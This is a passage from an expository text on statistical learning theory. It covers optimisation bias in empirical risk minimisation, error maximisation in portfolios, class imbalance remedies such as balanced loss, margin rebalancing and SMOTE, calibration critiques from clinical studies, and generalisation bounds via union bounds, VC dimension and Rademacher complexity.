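More alternatives make this worse. If the shipper compares the courier with the ten uninsured carriers, each with its own record of 500 shipments, there is a 99% chance that at least one carrier has a spotless record and the shipper chooses the wrong option. The expected excess loss rises from 0.37 to 0.99.

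Noise can also lead the shipper to reject a good risk. If the courier charges 3, uninsured shipping is the better choice, but it looks worse if two or more of the 500 shipments are lost, which happens 26% of the time. The shipper then pays 3 instead of an average of 2. The courier costs exactly what the shipper expected, so the shipper is not disappointed and cannot discover the mistake by comparing the bill with the forecast.

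### Error maximisation in portfolios

Investors met the problem in mean-variance optimisation, Harry Markowitz's method of choosing a portfolio. The investor estimates each asset's expected return and risk, and the correlations between assets, then calculates the portfolio with the best trade-off between return and variance. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's main fault is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in these estimates, and that without constraints it can do worse than investing equally in every asset.

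An investor is disappointed for the same reason as the shipper, but can also buy more of whatever looks attractive. *Error Maximization*, a chapter for practitioners, explains that the optimiser puts too much money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated and whose risks and correlations they have underestimated. Adding more asset classes usually makes the problem worse.

However, the same chapter treats the idea that optimised portfolios are *hypersensitive* to such errors as a fallacy, and Kritzman argued in 2006 that talk of error maximisation was hype. There is a reasonable case for this view, and Smith and Winkler's separation results support it. A small error can move a lot of money between two nearly interchangeable assets without doing much harm, and it moves little money between two very different ones.

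Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?*, tested portfolio optimisation on Kritzman's examples. For eight countries' stock indices, Michaud treated the historical returns and correlations as the truth, simulated 60-month samples and optimised a portfolio on each. Michaud then used these assumed true values to calculate each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The best possible portfolio had a ratio of 37%. The optimised portfolios averaged 30%, while equal weighting, which uses no data, achieved 35%. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different indices, optimisation did about as well as equal weighting.

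An investor with full knowledge would get 37%, so the drop to 30% measures excess loss and not just disappointment. The eight indices had nearly identical returns, so confusing one with another should have done little harm, but it did enough for the optimised portfolio to lose to equal weighting. Equal weighting does well here because the assets are so alike and 60 months is a short record for estimating eight returns and all their correlations, so the result doesn't show that it is generally better. Michaud may have an interest in the result, since he runs a firm whose founder's name is on a competing optimisation method, but the simulation is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

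### The bias falls steadily as data accumulate

On average, the lowest empirical loss is below the best achievable expected loss. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* that this bias never grows as the sample size increases. Norkin and colleagues proved the same result independently.

The proof starts from n + 1 observations. Leave out each observation in turn, which gives n + 1 smaller samples of size *n*. For any decision, the average loss over the full sample equals the average of its losses over these smaller samples. ERM on the full sample has to use one decision for all of them. Choosing a separate decision for each smaller sample can only lower the total, so the lowest loss on the full sample is at least the average of the lowest losses on the smaller ones. Taking expectations gives

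E[lowest loss with n + 1 observations] ≥ E[lowest loss with n observations].

Mak and colleagues attribute the bias to "inside information". The optimiser fits the decision only to the outcomes in the sample, but the decision is then used where any possible outcome can occur. A retailer with a single day's record orders exactly that day's demand and expects to pay nothing. The expected value of the lowest average cost is 16.7 with two days of data, 25 with three, 30 with four or five, and 37.1 with 100, close to the true minimum of 37.5. This value never falls as days are added, though it can stay the same, as it does between four days and five.

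The theorem allows the bias to fall slowly. Dentcheva and Lin (2021), in *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization*, report that in many of their numerical experiments it shrank slowly and could still matter in large samples. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the chance of an over-optimistic estimate doesn't disappear either. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, symmetric errors, the lowest estimate is too low unless all three are too high, so it is too low seven times in eight. More data make the error smaller but don't change that probability.

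A falling bias doesn't mean that every additional observation improves the decision, either. For the shipper choosing between the courier at 1 and uninsured shipping at 2, the results are:

| Shipments on record | Average lowest estimate (true minimum 1) | Chance of choosing uninsured shipping |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 1,001 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

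The jump between 1,000 and 1,001 shipments comes from records with exactly one loss. With 1,000 shipments, one loss makes the estimate exactly 1, and the shipper breaks the tie in favour of the courier. With 1,001, the estimate falls to 0.999, and the shipper goes uninsured. The bias barely changes, because 0.999 is so close to 1, but the expected excess loss triples.

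## How does class imbalance lead to a poor classifier?

The shipper chose badly when a record happened to contain too few losses. A two-class classifier can go wrong in the same way if its sample happens to contain too few examples of one class. It can also do badly on a class that really is rare, and it can do badly if it has enough adjustable parameters to fit every record in the sample. People call all three problems class imbalance, but the remedies differ. More data soon corrects for an unlucky sample and eventually for too many parameters, but it doesn't help with a class that really is rare, because that class still contributes very little to the average loss that ERM minimises.

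### An unlucky sample from two equally common classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common, but the sample has only 20 records. The sample will split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 11.5% of the time. In Bennouna and Van Parys's example of statistical error in classification, this kind of imbalance leads ERM to reduce the error on the over-represented class and increase it on the other.

To see how much harm this does, suppose each record has a single measurement *x*, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and with mean 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The best rule predicts A whenever *x* is above 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of each class.

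By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class A are 2*x* plus the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. Suppose a classifier already has the correct slope of 2 and only has to fit the intercept. If A has 6 of the 20 records and B has 14, and the records are otherwise typical of their classes, minimising cross-entropy gives an intercept of ln(6/14), or −0.85, instead of 0. The classifier then predicts A only when *x* is above 0.42. Its error on A rises to 28.2% and its error on B falls to 7.7%, so the average of the two rises from 15.9% to 18.0%.

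The effect shrinks quickly as the sample grows. A split as uneven as 70 to 30 occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 100 records. The table gives the errors when the number of class A records is one standard deviation below half the sample.

| Records | Split | Error on the under-sampled class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61 : 39 | 22.0% | 16.5% |
| 100 | 55 : 45 | 18.4% | 16.0% |
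| 1,000 | 51.6 : 48.4 | 16.6% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 50.5 : 49.5 | 16.1% | 15.9% |

The under-sampled class's error exceeds 15.9% by about 24/√n percentage points, but the average error exceeds it by only about 12/n points. The average's excess shrinks faster as n grows because, near the best threshold, a small shift lowers one class's error by almost exactly as much as it raises the other's.

Someone who knows that the classes are equally common can correct the intercept, but this usually gains little. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 kinds of clinical dataset in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. In a third of them, the two outcomes were equally common, so a correction could only remove imbalance that arose by chance. Even in those datasets, models without a correction had equal or better calibration (agreement between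 predicted risks and observed frequencies).

### A class that really is rare

Now suppose that class A makes up only 1% of the population, with the same two bell curves. With a minority share of *p*, the expected loss of a rule is

L = p × (average loss on A) + (1 − p) × (average loss on B).

Someone who knew the whole distribution would minimise the error rate by predicting A only when *x* is above 2.30. This rule misses 90% of class A, and its overall error is 0.95%, barely lower than the 1% from always predicting B. It is still the best rule for this loss, so its excess loss is zero, and ERM gets closer to it as the sample grows. Missing most of class A is therefore not overfitting, and a larger sample will not fix it.

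Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2024), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, trace the neglect to the formula above. When *p* is tiny, the term for class A is negligible, so minimising L is almost the same as minimising the loss on B. This is a serious fault in medical diagnosis or aircraft engine monitoring, where a missed case can have severe consequences.

The usual remedy is to minimise the **balanced loss**, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is:

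balanced loss = ½ × (average loss on A) + ½ × (average loss on B).

The rule that minimises it puts the threshold back at 0. Applied to 10,000 people, of whom 100 belong to class A, the two rules do as follows on average:

| Rule with the lowest | Cases of A found | False alarms | Overall error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 10 | 5 | 0.95% | 45% |
| Balanced loss | 84 | 1,571 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

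Which rule is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The balanced loss treats one missed case as equal to 99 false alarms because class B is 99 times as common as class A, not because of any judgement about harm. A clinic that would accept only ten false alarms to find one more case should use a smaller weight.

The two losses also correspond to different thresholds on the probability of class A given the input. Predicting A when this probability is at least one half minimises the ordinary error rate. To minimise the balanced error rate, the threshold should be *p* instead, which here means predicting A for anyone whose risk is above average.

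### How much data the balanced loss needs

We estimate the balanced loss from a sample by averaging the losses separately over the rare and common records, then taking the mean of the two averages. With 100 rare records and 9,900 common ones, each rare record counts 99 times as much as a common one, so the estimate depends heavily on those 100 records. If a fraction p of the n records are rare, the standard error of the rare-record average shrinks like 1/√(np) instead of 1/√n.

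Aghbalou and colleagues prove that the same quantity, np, determines a bound on the excess balanced loss of the chosen classifier. When the set of candidate classifiers has limited complexity, this excess is at most of order 1/√(np). The bound improves to order 1/(np) under a further condition, which logistic regression meets if its inputs and coefficients are bounded and neither class is degenerate. Earlier guarantees, including one in *Class-Weighted Classification* (2020), were of order 1/(p√n). The table compares the three bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

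| Order of the bound | Value at n = 10,000 and p = 0.01 | Records needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(p√n) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/√(np) | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 1/(np), under the further condition | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The earlier bound is at least 1 whenever *p* is 1/√n or less, which makes it useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

The improvement comes from using the variance of the loss instead of its range, as in the use of Bernstein's inequality for the uninsured shipments. Giving the rare class its full weight means dividing its losses by *p*, so a single record can contribute as much as 1/p. Using the range gives an error of (1/p)/√n. But only a fraction *p* of the records contribute to this term, so its variance is at most p × (1/p)², or 1/p. Using the variance gives an error of √(1/p)/√n, or 1/√(np).

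The 1/(np) result applies to a loss whose weights use the minority share in the sample, not the true share. A sample that should contain 100 rare records will often contain 90 or 110, so the weights can easily be 10% off. Aghbalou and colleagues leave open whether the rate also holds with the true share, but their simulations suggest that it does. They trained a logistic classifier with two inputs on samples of 100 to 10,000 records, making the minority share smaller as the sample grew. The excess loss, measured with the true share, fell at the same rate as 1/(np). However, these simulations used only one simple family of distributions.

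Having few rare-class records also limits nearest-neighbour classifiers, which classify a new input using the *k* records most similar to it. The balanced version predicts the rare class when its share among those neighbours is at least its share in the whole sample. Aghbalou and colleagues show that this works in large samples if *kp*, the expected number of rare neighbours, keeps growing with the sample size *n*, and *k* remains a small fraction of *n*. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 50, the expected number is only 0.5. In their simulations, the balanced error stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, when *kp* was small.

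*Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) recounts a result about logistic regression that Owen proved in 2007. If the number of common records grows without limit while the number of rare records stays fixed, the fitted coefficients depend on the rare records only through their average. For example, adding more records of healthy patients can't show how sick patients differ from one another.

### When the classifier can fit every record

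The examples so far had one or two inputs, but many classifiers have thousands, and the guarantees above weaken as the number of inputs *d* grows. For a linear rule, the 1/√(np) bound includes a factor of about √d, so it is useless once there are more inputs than rare records. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse this case in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*.

A linear rule multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and adds an intercept. It predicts the minority class if this score is positive. With enough coefficients, there is often a rule that classifies every training record correctly, in which case the data are linearly separable. Cross-entropy then has no minimum, because scaling up such a rule's coefficients and intercept always brings it closer to zero. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a linear rule, keeps making the coefficients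 larger while their direction approaches that of a support vector machine (SVM).

An SVM is the rule with the largest margin. When the coefficient vector has length 1, a rule's margin is the smallest distance by which any training record's score lies on the correct side of zero. Because of the link with gradient descent, results about SVMs also describe logistic regression on separable data.

Lyu and colleagues analyse a model in which the inputs of each class are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction. The minority class is centred at μ and the majority at −μ, so the length |μ| measures how far apart the classes are. Their main simulation has *n* = 10,000 records, *d* = 4,000 inputs, a minority share of *p* = 0.15 and |μ| = 1.75.

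A record's score is positive when the classifier labels it correctly, whichever class it belongs to. For new records, which were not used in training, the scores in each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The curve is centred at ρ|μ| + β₀ for the minority and ρ|μ| − β₀ for the majority, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the fitted direction and the true one, and β₀ is the intercept. With imbalanced classes, β₀ is negative, so the minority's curve lies closer to zero and a larger share of minority records is misclassified.

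The training records look different, because the coefficients were chosen to suit them. An SVM can use accidental features of the training inputs to raise the scores of records that would otherwise score badly. If the margin is κ, then

training score = max(κ, the score of a comparable new record).

Training raises any training score that would have been below κ to exactly κ and leaves the others unchanged. No training record remains on the wrong side, so the training error is zero. But the scores of new records still follow the full bell curves, including the lower parts, so the classifier still gets some of them wrong.

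In large samples, the coefficients' average squared push can't exceed (1 − ρ²)d/n, so a higher ratio of inputs to records allows a larger push. The SVM uses the direction and intercept that give the largest margin within this limit.

This limit also explains why the minority suffers more. If we move the boundary slightly towards the minority, every minority record below the margin needs a slightly larger push, and every majority record below it needs a slightly smaller one. Since the limit applies to squared pushes, the move is worthwhile as long as the majority's pushes add up to more than the minority's. The boundary therefore ends up where the two totals are equal. With 1,500 minority records and 8,500 majority records, the average minority record gets a push 5.7 times as large as the average majority record's, and a larger push on a training record corresponds to a lower score for a new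 one.

According to their equations, 61% of the minority's training records in this simulation lie exactly at the margin, compared with only 18% of the majority's. The classifier makes no errors on the training records, but it misclassifies 25% of new minority records and 3% of new majority records.

Part of that difference comes from one class being rare, and the rest from overfitting. To separate the two, the table also includes rules that use the true centres. The next part explains the correction in the third row.

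| Rule | Minority error | Majority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres known, lowest overall error | 10.5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| SVM | 25.1% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| SVM with rebalanced margins | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Centres known, lowest balanced error | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Even when the centres are known, minimising the overall error gives an error of 10.5% on the minority class and 1.2% on the majority class. Fitting the rule to the sample adds about 15 percentage points to the minority's error and 2 to the majority's.

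The formulas are exact only in the limit as *n* and *d* grow in proportion, and only when each class has a bell-shaped distribution. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in three real datasets. For the images and reviews, they used an existing neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, and trained only a linear rule on those numbers.

| Data | Inputs | Records | Minority share |
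|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in single cells, two types of T cell | 2,000 | 953 | 20% |
| Photographs of deer and dogs | 512 | 555 | 10% |
| Film reviews, negative and positive | 768 | 6,377 | 2% |

In all three cases, a bell curve cut off at the margin fitted the training scores, and the minority class did worse on new records. The film reviews are the most instructive case because only about 128 records belong to the minority, even though there are eight times as many records as inputs. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged the fit from plots, and the experiments don't cover networks that learn their features from the imbalanced data.

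More data reduces this kind of overfitting. Once *n*/*d* is large enough that no rule can separate the classes, a milder distortion of the training scores replaces the sharp cut-off, and this distortion disappears as *n*/*d* grows. The classifier still neglects the minority class because that class is rare.

### Rebalancing the margin

Reweighting the loss can fix poor performance on a rare class in small problems, but it does almost nothing on separable data. If a rule can bring the loss on every record to zero, it can also bring any weighted average of those losses to zero, so the weights don't affect the direction training ends up in. Duplicating the rare records doesn't help either, because a copy has the same margin as the original.

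Margin rebalancing requires the minority class's margin to be τ times as large as the majority's, with τ greater than 1. Lyu and colleagues prove that this changes only the intercept, not the direction of the coefficients. It therefore moves the boundary away from the minority class, which lowers the minority's error and raises the majority's. The balanced error is lowest when the two errors are equal.

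In the simulation, the best τ is about 4.4. It cuts the minority's error from 25.1% to 10.3% and the balanced error from 14.1% to 10.3%, but it raises the overall error from 6.4% to 10.3%. The best τ depends on the minority share, the separation of the classes and *n*/*d* in a complicated way, but it grows roughly like 1/√p when the minority share is small.

Rebalancing can't bring the balanced error down to the 4.0% that is possible when the centres are known, because it moves the boundary without changing the fitted direction, which is about 44 degrees away from the true one. Correcting the direction takes more records or another way of estimating it.

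Whether rebalancing is worth doing depends on how well separated the classes are. Lyu and colleagues find three regimes as the minority class becomes rarer and *d*, *n* and |μ| grow. Which regime applies depends on d/(np), the number of inputs per minority record.

| Signal | Inputs per minority record | What happens in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| High | Well below \|μ\|² | Both errors vanish without rebalancing |
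| Moderate | Between \|μ\|² and \|μ\|⁴ | Without rebalancing, the rule misses the whole minority; with a suitable τ, both errors vanish |
| Low | Well above \|μ\|⁴ | The balanced error is at least 50% for every τ |

The simulations used to check this pattern had 2,000 inputs and |μ|² growing as *d*^0.3. If all the constants are 1, |μ|² is about 10 and |μ|⁴ about 96. Plain training should then suffice with many more than 200 minority records, rebalancing should matter between about 20 and 200, and no choice of τ should help with far fewer than 20. These thresholds are orders of magnitude, since the theorem describes a limit and the boundaries are gradual in practice.

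In the moderate regime, an SVM that never predicts the minority class has still learned a useful direction, and only its intercept is badly wrong. A researcher who saw it miss every minority record might wrongly conclude that the inputs contained no information about the minority class, when moving the boundary would have fixed the problem.

### Making synthetic records

Many practitioners add artificial rare records to the sample instead of changing the loss. The best-known method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), picks a rare record at random, then one of its *k* nearest neighbours among the other rare records, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them. It repeats this until the classes are the same size.

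Theory for the method arrived only recently. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, prove what they believe are the first bounds on how far the average loss over SMOTE's records can stray from the true average over the rare class. With n₁ real rare records, the error is at most of order

1/√n₁ + (k/n₁)^(1/d).

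The first term is the ordinary sampling error from having n₁ records, which synthetic data can't remove. The second arises because a synthetic record isn't drawn from the true distribution. It can be wrong by as much as the distance between neighbours, and with many inputs even the nearest neighbours are far apart. With *k* = 5 and 100 rare records, the second term is 0.22 for two inputs and 0.74 for ten. Reducing it to 0.1 with ten inputs would take 50 billion rare records.

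This is an upper bound, and SMOTE may do much better. But the bound gives no reason to prefer SMOTE to simply reweighting the real records, whose bound has no such second term. Ahmad and colleagues take their result as support for the usual choice of *k* = 5, because a small *k* keeps the second term small. This support is fairly weak, because in the full version of the bound a larger number replaces *k* whenever *k* is small. That number is at least 15 for 100 rare records and two inputs, so the guarantee is the same for *k* = 5 and *k* = 15.

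They also analyse a variant that adds random noise of width *h* to existing rare records, which makes the second term proportional to *h*. In their experiments, choosing *h* carefully helped nearest-neighbour and similar classifiers considerably, but made less difference to logistic regression.

### The objection from calibration

Some medical statisticians think most of this rebalancing is a mistake. A doctor often needs a patient's probability of disease, not just a yes or no, and rebalancing distorts the probabilities. Making the classes equally common in training multiplies everyone's predicted odds of belonging to the rare class by (1 − p)/p, where p is that class's original share. If p is 1%, a patient whose true risk is 1% gets a predicted risk of 50%, and one whose true risk is 8.3% gets 90%.

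van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, show the effect in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. They trained logistic models on the original data and on data balanced by discarding common records, duplicating rare ones or using SMOTE. The original models needed almost no adjustment to their predicted log-odds, about 0.05. The balanced ones needed adjustments of between −1.32 and −1.50. The class counts alone predict −1.44.

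Rebalancing did not make the models better at telling the classes apart, as measured by the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with cancer a higher risk than a random patient without it. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all the models. At the usual threshold of 50%, the balanced models did find more cancers, about 70% compared with 31% for the original logistic model. But lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had a similar effect and left the probabilities intact. This matches the theory, in which the rule with the lowest balanced error predicts the rare class whenever its probability is at least *p*.

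A larger comparison found similar results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes that affected 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. Balancing the classes lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by 0.029 to 0.080. The AUROC clearly improved in only one case, a model of low blood sugar in intensive care. Discarding records from the more common class raised that model's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but also raised its squared error from 0.016 to 0.118.

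The distortion can often be undone, but this only restores what a model trained on the original data already had, so it is hardly an argument for rebalancing. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, give a formula that converts the probabilities from a model trained on balanced data back to the original scale. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated and told the classes apart equally well. van den Goorbergh and colleagues also repaired nearly all their simulated models by refitting the intercept. The exception was a logistic model with 24 inputs, trained on about 25 records from each class because balancing had discarded the rest. The repair is less dependable for more flexible methods, such as random forests, and Carriero and colleagues found that it didn't always work.

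A better reply is that this evidence comes mostly from problems with many more records than inputs. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated models with 3 to 24 inputs and at least 2,500 patients. In such problems, a plain model gives reliable probabilities, and adjusting the threshold is enough.

On separable data, changing the threshold hardly changes any prediction, because training makes the coefficients so large that nearly every predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. In the simulation with 4,000 inputs, the boundary needs to move by 0.60 to equalise the two errors. If training has brought the coefficients to a length of 100, lowering the threshold from 50% to 15%, the minority share, moves the boundary by only 0.017. To get the lower balanced error, the intercept has to be set another way, for instance by rebalancing the margin.

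The probabilities are unreliable in this setting even if the coefficient vector is kept at length 1. Lyu and colleagues found that calibration got worse as the minority class became rarer, even though they used the best τ throughout. It improved as the number of records per input increased.

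## How fast does the gap shrink with many candidate decisions?

Suppose we want to predict from the ID numbers of a university's 2,000 students whether each student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. ID numbers carry no information about birthdays. The data are the birthdays of 1,000 students drawn at random, possibly with repeats, and the candidates are all the ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the 2,000 numbers. Some candidate fits all the records, so ERM returns a rule with an empirical loss of 0. For students outside the sample, that rule is right half the time on average. At least half the students are outside the sample, so the expected loss is at least 0.25, and because of the repeats it averages about 0.30. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) uses a similar example to show how selection affects an estimate.

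For a single rule and 1,000 records, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the empirical loss is within 0.043 of the expected loss in at least 95% of samples. This holds for every candidate here, yet the chosen rule's estimate is off by about 0.30 every time. Both can be true because each rule has its own small set of misleading samples, and for any sample ERM can find a rule whose empirical loss is far too low. The 0.043 margin therefore applies only to a rule chosen before anyone looks at the data.

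Uniform convergence gets round this with a margin that holds for all the candidates at once, and so for whichever one ERM returns.

### A margin for every candidate

Suppose there are *k* candidates, with losses between 0 and 1. For one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than ε, in either direction, to 2 exp(−2nε²). The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Adding up over the candidates gives

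P(at least one estimate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin that holds for every candidate with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, 2k/δ is 40,000, and its logarithm is 10.6.

| Candidates | Margin with 1,000 records | Margin with 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.0043 |
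| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.0073 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.094 | 0.0094 |

The excess loss is at most the sum of two estimation errors. For 1,000 candidates, this limit is 0.146 with 1,000 records and 0.0146 with 100,000. The best candidate doesn't depend on the sample, so its estimate needs only the margin for a single decision. If we use that smaller margin and split the 5% evenly between the two errors, the limit for 1,000 records falls from 0.146 to 0.116.

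For a given margin, the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Going from one candidate to 1,000 takes 2.9 times as much data, and going from 1,000 to a million takes another 1.7 times. This slow growth depends on Hoeffding's exponential bound. If we used Chebyshev's inequality for each candidate instead, the margin for 1,000 candidates and 1,000 records would be 2.2, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Van der Laan makes the related point that a purely asymptotic rate for each of many errors doesn't show that they all shrink together at that rate when the number of errors grows with *n*.

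The union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two candidates are ever misjudged on the same sample. When the errors are independent, this overstates the margin only slightly. If the losses were independent fair coin tosses, the exact margin for 1,000 candidates and 1,000 records would be about 0.064, not far below the union bound's 0.073. The bound overstates the margin much more when candidates are similar, because they tend to be misjudged on the same samples.

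Seldin's "Occam's razor" bound lets us divide the 5% unequally among the candidates, as long as we choose the shares before the data arrive. If we only guard against estimates that are too low, equal shares give each of the 1,000 candidates a margin of 0.070. Giving half of the 5% to one favourite lowers its margin to 0.043 and raises the margin for the other 999 only to 0.073, so picking the wrong favourite does little harm.

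### From a finite list to a continuous range

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) reports that Bagnall and Stewart wrote a computer-checked proof of the finite bound in 2019 and applied it to small neural networks. It also points out the bound's main limitation, that a model with even one continuous parameter has infinitely many candidates.

Rounding is one way to handle this. The retailer can order any amount between 0 and 100, and the cost on any day is between 0 and 300. With 10,000 days of records, the margin for all 101 whole-number orders is 300 × 0.0204, or 6.1. Any other order is within half a unit of a whole number, and a change of half a unit shifts the empirical and expected costs by at most 1.5 each, or 3 together. Every order's estimate is therefore within 6.1 + 3, or 9.1, of its expected cost. Rounding to tenths instead gives 1,001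 orders, which raises the margin for the listed orders to 6.9 but reduces the allowance for rounding to 0.3, so the total falls to 7.2.

With *d* parameters, a grid of 1,000 values per parameter has 1,000^d points, so the natural logarithm of the number of candidates is about 6.9*d*. Putting that into the formula gives a margin that scales as √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor that comes from refining the grid as *n* grows.

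This argument works only if the loss changes gradually with the decision. A classifier's error count jumps whenever the boundary crosses a record, so we need another way to reduce infinitely many classifiers to a finite number.

### VC dimension

A threshold rule predicts "rare" whenever a single measurement is above some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but any two that fall between the same neighbouring records classify the whole sample identically. On 1,000 records with different measurements, these rules can produce only 1,001 of the 2^1,000 possible patterns of predictions.

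A set of rules **shatters** a group of points if it can produce every pattern of labels on them. The **VC dimension**, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest group that the rules can shatter. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1, because they shatter any single point, but no threshold labels the lower of two points rare and the higher one common. Seldin gives the example of straight boundaries through the origin of a plane. These produce all four patterns on two suitably placed points, but at most six of the eight patterns on three points, so their VC dimension is 2.

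For linear rules with an intercept, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, which is the number of inputs plus one. But the two can differ for other rules. Rules that predict by the sign of sin(θx) have one parameter, θ, but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably chosen points.

The importance of VC dimension comes from Sauer's lemma. If the VC dimension is *d*, the number of patterns on *n* points is at most n^d + 1, which grows far more slowly than 2^n. We can't simply apply the union bound to these patterns, though, because they depend on the sample. The proof gets round this with an imaginary second sample of the same size:

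1. If some rule's empirical loss is far below its expected loss, it will probably also be well below that rule's average loss on the second sample.
2. Drawing two samples of *n* is equivalent to drawing 2*n* records and then splitting them at random.
3. Once we have the 2*n* records, the list of possible patterns is fixed, and only the split is random. The union bound therefore applies to the patterns.

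Seldin's version of the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

L ≤ Lₙ + √( 8 ln(2((2n)^d + 1)/δ) / n ).

At 95% confidence, the VC formula gives threshold rules a margin of 0.30 with 1,000 records and 0.036 with 100,000. These margins are wide for such a simple set of rules, mostly because of the constants in the formula. A computer that stores each of d parameters in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32d) rules, so the bound for finite sets of rules also applies. For a linear rule with ten parameters and 100,000 records, this crude count gives a margin of 0.034, compared with 0.10 from the VC formula. VC analysis is more useful for showing which sets of rules have a finite margin than for calculating a tight one.

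### Fitting random signs

**Rademacher complexity** measures how well the candidates can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign σᵢ to each record, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the candidate whose losses best match the signs, with high losses where the sign is + and low ones where it is −. The Rademacher complexity is the average quality of this match:

Rₙ = E[ max over *x* of (1/n) (σ₁ℓ(*x*, z₁) + … + σₙℓ(*x*, zₙ)) ].

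With a single candidate there is nothing to choose, so the signs cancel on average and Rₙ is 0. If the losses are 0 or 1 and each pattern of signs has a candidate that matches it, Rₙ is one half.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the standard result that the largest value of L − Lₙ over all candidates is at most 2Rₙ on average. The signs in Rₙ again come from the imaginary second sample, because swapping a record with its counterpart there reverses the sign of that pair's contribution. The factor of 2 arises because there are two samples. For losses between 0 and 1, changing one record moves the largest gap by at most 1/n, so this gap is usually close to its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap is at most 2Rₙ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

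For threshold rules we can work out Rₙ almost exactly. If we sort the records by measurement and add up the signs one at a time from the top, the running total is a random walk. The best threshold is where the walk peaks, at an average height of about 0.8√n. Dividing by *n* gives an Rₙ of about 0.025 for 1,000 records. The 95% margin is then about 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, compared with 0.30 from the VC formula.

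*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the intuition that if a set of candidates can't fit random noise well, its performance on the sample is a reliable guide to its true performance. It also gives a slightly looser bound that uses a version of Rₙ calculated from the sample. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes how to estimate that version by repeatedly flipping labels at random and finding the best-fitting rule. This takes a lot of computation even for small models, since each repetition is a new optimisation. An exact calculation is infeasible for the largest neural networks, according to *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

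### The square-root rate

*Introduction to Machine Learning* also bounds Rademacher complexity by (3/√n) √(2*d* ln(en/*d*)), where *d* is the VC dimension of the classifiers. The logarithm is an artefact of the proof, and Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016) restate a result without it in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*. If the records are independent draws, the expected excess loss of ERM is at most a constant times √(*d*/n), whatever the distribution.

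Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Similarity Measure Between Functions with Applications to Statistical Learning and Optimization*, give the same rate for decisions with *d* continuous parameters. They assume that the possible decisions form a closed, bounded and convex set, and that very large losses are exponentially rare. The constant then depends on the size of the set and the spread of the losses.

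Under either set of assumptions, a decision with twice as many parameters needs about twice as much data.

### Two decisions that no method can tell apart

Better proofs alone can't remove the square-root rate. Suppose the records are labels, A or B, with no inputs, and the only candidates are "always predict A" and "always predict B". The share of A in the population is either 51.2% or 48.8%, but we don't know which. The two candidates' error rates therefore differ by 0.024, and we don't know which is lower.

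A sample of 1,000 records contains 512 A's on average if A is more common and 488 if it is less common, with a standard deviation of about 16 in both cases. ERM chooses the sample's majority label, and this is the wrong choice in about 23% of samples. No other method can do better in both cases, because the count of A's contains all the useful information, and a rule that switched to A at a lower count would make fewer mistakes when A is more common but more when it isn't.

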